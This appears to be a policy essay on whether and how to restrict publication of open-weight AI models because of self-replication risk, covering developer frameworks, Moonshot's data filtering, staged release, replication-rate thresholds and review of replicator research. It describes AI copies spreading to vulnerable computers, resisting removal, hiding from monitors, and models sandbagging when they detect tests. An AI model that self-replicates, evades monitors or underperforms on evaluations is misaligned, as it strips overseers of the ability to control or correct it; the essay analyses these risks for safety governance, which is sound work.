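A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. Waiting is therefore valuable if people are likely to learn something in the meantime, even if they think an outbreak is unlikely. This argument doesn't rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Researchers have shown that open-weight models can replicate on vulnerable computers, and small models are improving quickly. Once a copy is running on someone else's machine, the developer can't filter its requests, close its account or switch it off. The developer also can't rely on refusals, because anyone can train them out of the model.

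Supporters also object to waiting for proof, because the only conclusive proof that an AI system can spread across the internet would be an outbreak. Müller and colleagues write in their July reply to Boudry that "we should not wait until the risks become conspicuously imminent". This is a good argument against demanding certainty. It is weaker against demanding evidence, which researchers can gather without releasing anything by measuring success rates on sealed networks and counting exposed servers.

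The case for restricting release is much stronger for capable models small enough to run on common hardware than for larger ones. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and one said that a system as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present.

### Objections and replies

**Defenders and researchers need open models.** A company looking for weaknesses in its own network may not want to send the details to an AI provider, and the provider's filters may block the work anyway. Nearly all the experiments on self-replication used open-weight models. Supporters of restriction can reply that developers could give trusted users special access, as Anthropic already does by exempting some of them from its filters. But such schemes suit a bank or a large security company better than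 a volunteer who maintains free software, and they don't let a researcher examine or change the weights. A delay of a few months would harm defenders much less than a ban.

**Capable models are already public.** Nobody can withdraw Qwen3.6-27B, so restricting its successor would protect people only if the successor were more dangerous. Suppose each of 20 public models has an independent 1% chance per year of causing an outbreak. The total annual risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. Adding a similar model raises it to 19.0%, which is a weak reason to ban that model in particular. But if none of the 20 can sustain an outbreak and the new model can, the new model accounts for nearly all the risk. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the best one already available.

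This comparison can mislead if people repeat it for every release. Suppose the best public model has a reproduction number (*R*) of 0.5, and each new release raises *R* by 10%. Each increase is small, but the eighth release brings *R* to 1.07, which is high enough for an outbreak to sustain itself. A regulator would need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions slow the weakening of safeguards as companies respond to each other, but don't prevent it.

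**One country's limits move development elsewhere.** Every model that installed its own weights in Palisade Research's tests came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which a US ban would not have stopped. American developers might lose users to foreign ones, and the public would be no safer. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". National limits could still reduce the number of strong models in circulation, but the objection is largely correct, and the obvious remedy is an international agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. Their statement, which Clark reprints, was about automated AI research, but it describes the same problem, that companies and countries fear slowing down alone.

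**Restricting release concentrates power.** If only a few companies could hold the weights of capable models, they would decide who could use them, for what and at what price. A government could also pressure a few companies more easily than thousands of independent users. Müller and colleagues' plan calls for complete, centralized control, and whoever held that control might abuse it.

Anthropic's position shows why people worry that restrictions could give some companies power over others. It doesn't release Claude's weights, so limits on open-weight models would mostly affect its competitors, and it also produced the most widely reported warning about small open-weight models. This conflict of interest is a good reason for others to repeat its experiments, but not to dismiss its measurements. The concern about power applies much more to licensing than to narrower rules. For example, a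 ban on copying an AI onto computers without their owners' permission would give no company control over anyone else's model.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI dropped self-replication as a trigger

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its replication threshold from an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint. It explained in its change log that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have some limit in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require those safeguards.

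*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company for not explaining its reasoning. Anthropic did give a reason, but the criticism has some merit because the company did not publish the analysis that changed its mind. The thresholds in its July 2026 policy concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in important positions, and automated research. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

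Anthropic's decision is easier to defend for its own models than for models in general. Claude can install other companies' models on a vulnerable computer, but it can't install itself unless it obtains its own weights, which Anthropic guards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the ability to replicate is a better trigger for those models.

OpenAI's original framework, published in 2023, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on risk after it had added safeguards. One risk category was model autonomy, which included self-replication. In April 2025, OpenAI split up that category and made "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a subject for research instead. It said that its threat models, or accounts of how the ability could lead to harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI now requires safeguards only for abilities that pass five tests.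 The evidence from 2026 is stronger for some of these tests than for others.

| OpenAI's test | How self-replicating AI does on it |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible route to severe harm | Passes, since ordinary worms have disrupted hospitals |
| Evaluators can measure the ability | Partly passes, since they can measure success on test machines but not spread across the internet |
| The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, since Halstead and Righetti put worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya at around $100 billion |
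| The outcome was not achievable with the tools of 2021 | Partly passes, since worms existed but could not devise a new approach for each computer |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy | Probably passes if copies persist on neglected devices |

OpenAI's decision therefore depends mainly on how much damage it expects. Its threshold for severe harm is very high, and a government could reasonably choose a lower one. OpenAI itself uses a lower threshold of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law. That framework mentions a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures", but only as an example of the highest level of lost control, and OpenAI calls these levels exploratory. A replicator could spread among unprotected television boxes long before it reached that level.

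Hacking ability still triggers safeguards at OpenAI, which indirectly covers some replicators. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But a replicator that looks for devices without passwords needs far less skill, and a small model could replicate well while being only mediocre at hacking.

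These categories may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's current approach, described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protections against misuse after release. Sandboxes and monitoring work only while OpenAI controls the computers, so they would be little help with a model whose weights were public.

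### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. Removing the material therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the published model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

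If the reduction lowered the success rate of break-ins by the same proportion, *R* would fall by about 10%, which could stop an outbreak of self-replicating AI only if *R* had been between 1 and about 1.12. Clark reports that the Toronto-led team's worm found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those, and then replicated in 88% of cases using ready-made tools, for an overall rate of about 37%. A 10% cut in the exploitation rate would reduce the overall rate to about 33%.

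Removing attack material also doesn't make it any harder for a model to get a new copy running, the step Claude models struggled with most in Palisade Research's tests. Setting up a model is an ordinary programming task, and a developer couldn't remove that skill without ruining the model for legitimate users. Someone could also train the published model on the removed material.

Moonshot's experiment is still useful because the company gave a figure for the effect of filtering. It also suggests that users lost little. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the weights became public on November 4 and that by December 3 the model led the open-weight models on the Progress Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A developer that filtered more aggressively might get a larger effect. If cheap retraining could turn filtered models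 into replicators as easily as unfiltered ones, regulators should give developers little credit for filtering.

### Anthropic's pause and the bills in Congress

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause began in November 2026 and was still in force in early December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

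In its July policy, Anthropic had promised to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it clearly led its competitors or when all of them could show strong safety measures, though it said it might pause in other cases too. The direct effect of pausing alone is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The release pause may do more to prevent misuse of Anthropic's own models, but it does not affect open-weight models from other developers.

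Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). As of December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. One is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The other two are:

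- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

Approval before release is the most precautionary of these ideas, but its value against self-replication depends on how the law defines an advanced model. A definition based on training computation, like the EU and California thresholds, could miss a 27-billion-parameter model that copies itself. The bills could also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of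 2026.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own servers, then gives the weights to a few outside testers, and publishes them only if the testers find no serious problem. Moonshot had a short version of the first stage, releasing its model 12 days before publishing the weights. But watching people use a hosted model reveals little about self-replication, because they can't retrain it or move it to another computer. Testers need to have the weights and try hard to turn the model into a replicator. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for evaluations that include retraining if the company plans to publish a model's weights.

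Every additional tester makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 testers has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 39%, compared with about 5% for five testers. A small group working on the developer's computers would be safer, as long as the developer couldn't choose only friendly testers.

A developer should extend the stage if testers with a modest budget get the model to replicate much better than any public model, or if the model finds flaws that software companies need time to patch. It could shorten the stage if several independent groups tried and failed, or if an equally capable model was already public. A delay has downsides, and it would not reduce the risk if nobody used the time for testing or patching.

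### Limits based on measured replication

A regulator could instead set a limit on how well a model replicates and allow publication of any model below it. This would put a number on the thresholds that Rana and Singh want regulators to adopt before trying to control replication.

Suppose the regulator wants *R* to be below 0.5, to leave a margin for later improvements. If a typical copy would find 20 vulnerable computers with enough hardware before someone removed it, the model must succeed on fewer than 2.5% of them. By the 3/*n* rule for events that have never occurred, testers would need at least 120 attempts without a success. If a copy would find 100 such computers, the limit would be 0.5% and testers would need 600. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, 600 one-hour attempts on two rented machines would cost less than $10,000. This is very little compared with the cost of training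 a model, so the test would easily be a cost-effective precaution.

The weakest part of this test is the estimate of how many computers a copy would find. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts on easy targets. If a copy found 20 computers like those, *R* would be 6.6 and the model would fail. If it found only one, *R* would be 0.33 and the model would pass. Regulators should tighten the limit if surveys find many poorly secured servers with GPUs, or if models start to run well on household devices. They should relax it if defenders become quicker at removing unauthorized programs, or if models that do well in the test fail on volunteers' ordinary networks.

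Testers could still underestimate a model, because it might perform worse when it detects a test (sandbagging) and because someone may later build better software around it. Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness*, in which an agent rewrites its own prompts, skills and memory during a continuous run. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer can retest a hosted model and withdraw it, but can't recall published weights, so the limit for publishing weights should be stricter.

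### Review of replicator research

Rules for experiments that build AI replicators could follow the 2026 US policy on gain-of-function research by listing the outcomes that require independent review. These might be copies that spread to computers nobody had prepared for them, resist removal, hide from monitors, or improve as they spread. Researchers who unexpectedly got one of these results would have to stop and report it.

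A rule tied to US research grants would probably not cover most of this work. The main experiments came from a nonprofit, a team led from a Canadian university, and an AI company. Governments could instead pass a law that applies regardless of who funds the research, or ask cloud providers to require proof of review before hosting such an experiment.

Reviewers could often ask for a safer design instead of refusing permission. As the counterpart of a virologist's pseudotype, a capable AI system could install a weaker model that can't repeat the process, much as Zhou and Freeman used Llama 3.1. This would measure most of the skills involved without producing a chain of copies. Only experiments on later generations would need a model that can copy itself.

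Publication needs a separate review, because an experiment can be safe to run but dangerous to describe in full. The Toronto-led team's plan to show the withheld parts of its work only to vetted researchers is a reasonable compromise. The team could publish more if others independently developed the same design or defenders learned to stop it reliably.

Regulators should make reviews stricter if an experimental replicator escapes or if criminals use a published design. They could relax reviews if experience showed that certain experiments were safe, as NIH did with its rules on recombinant DNA. Routine measurements of success rates should need little review from the start. If researchers had to wait months for a board to approve these measurements, regulators would lack the evidence to decide which models are safe to publish.
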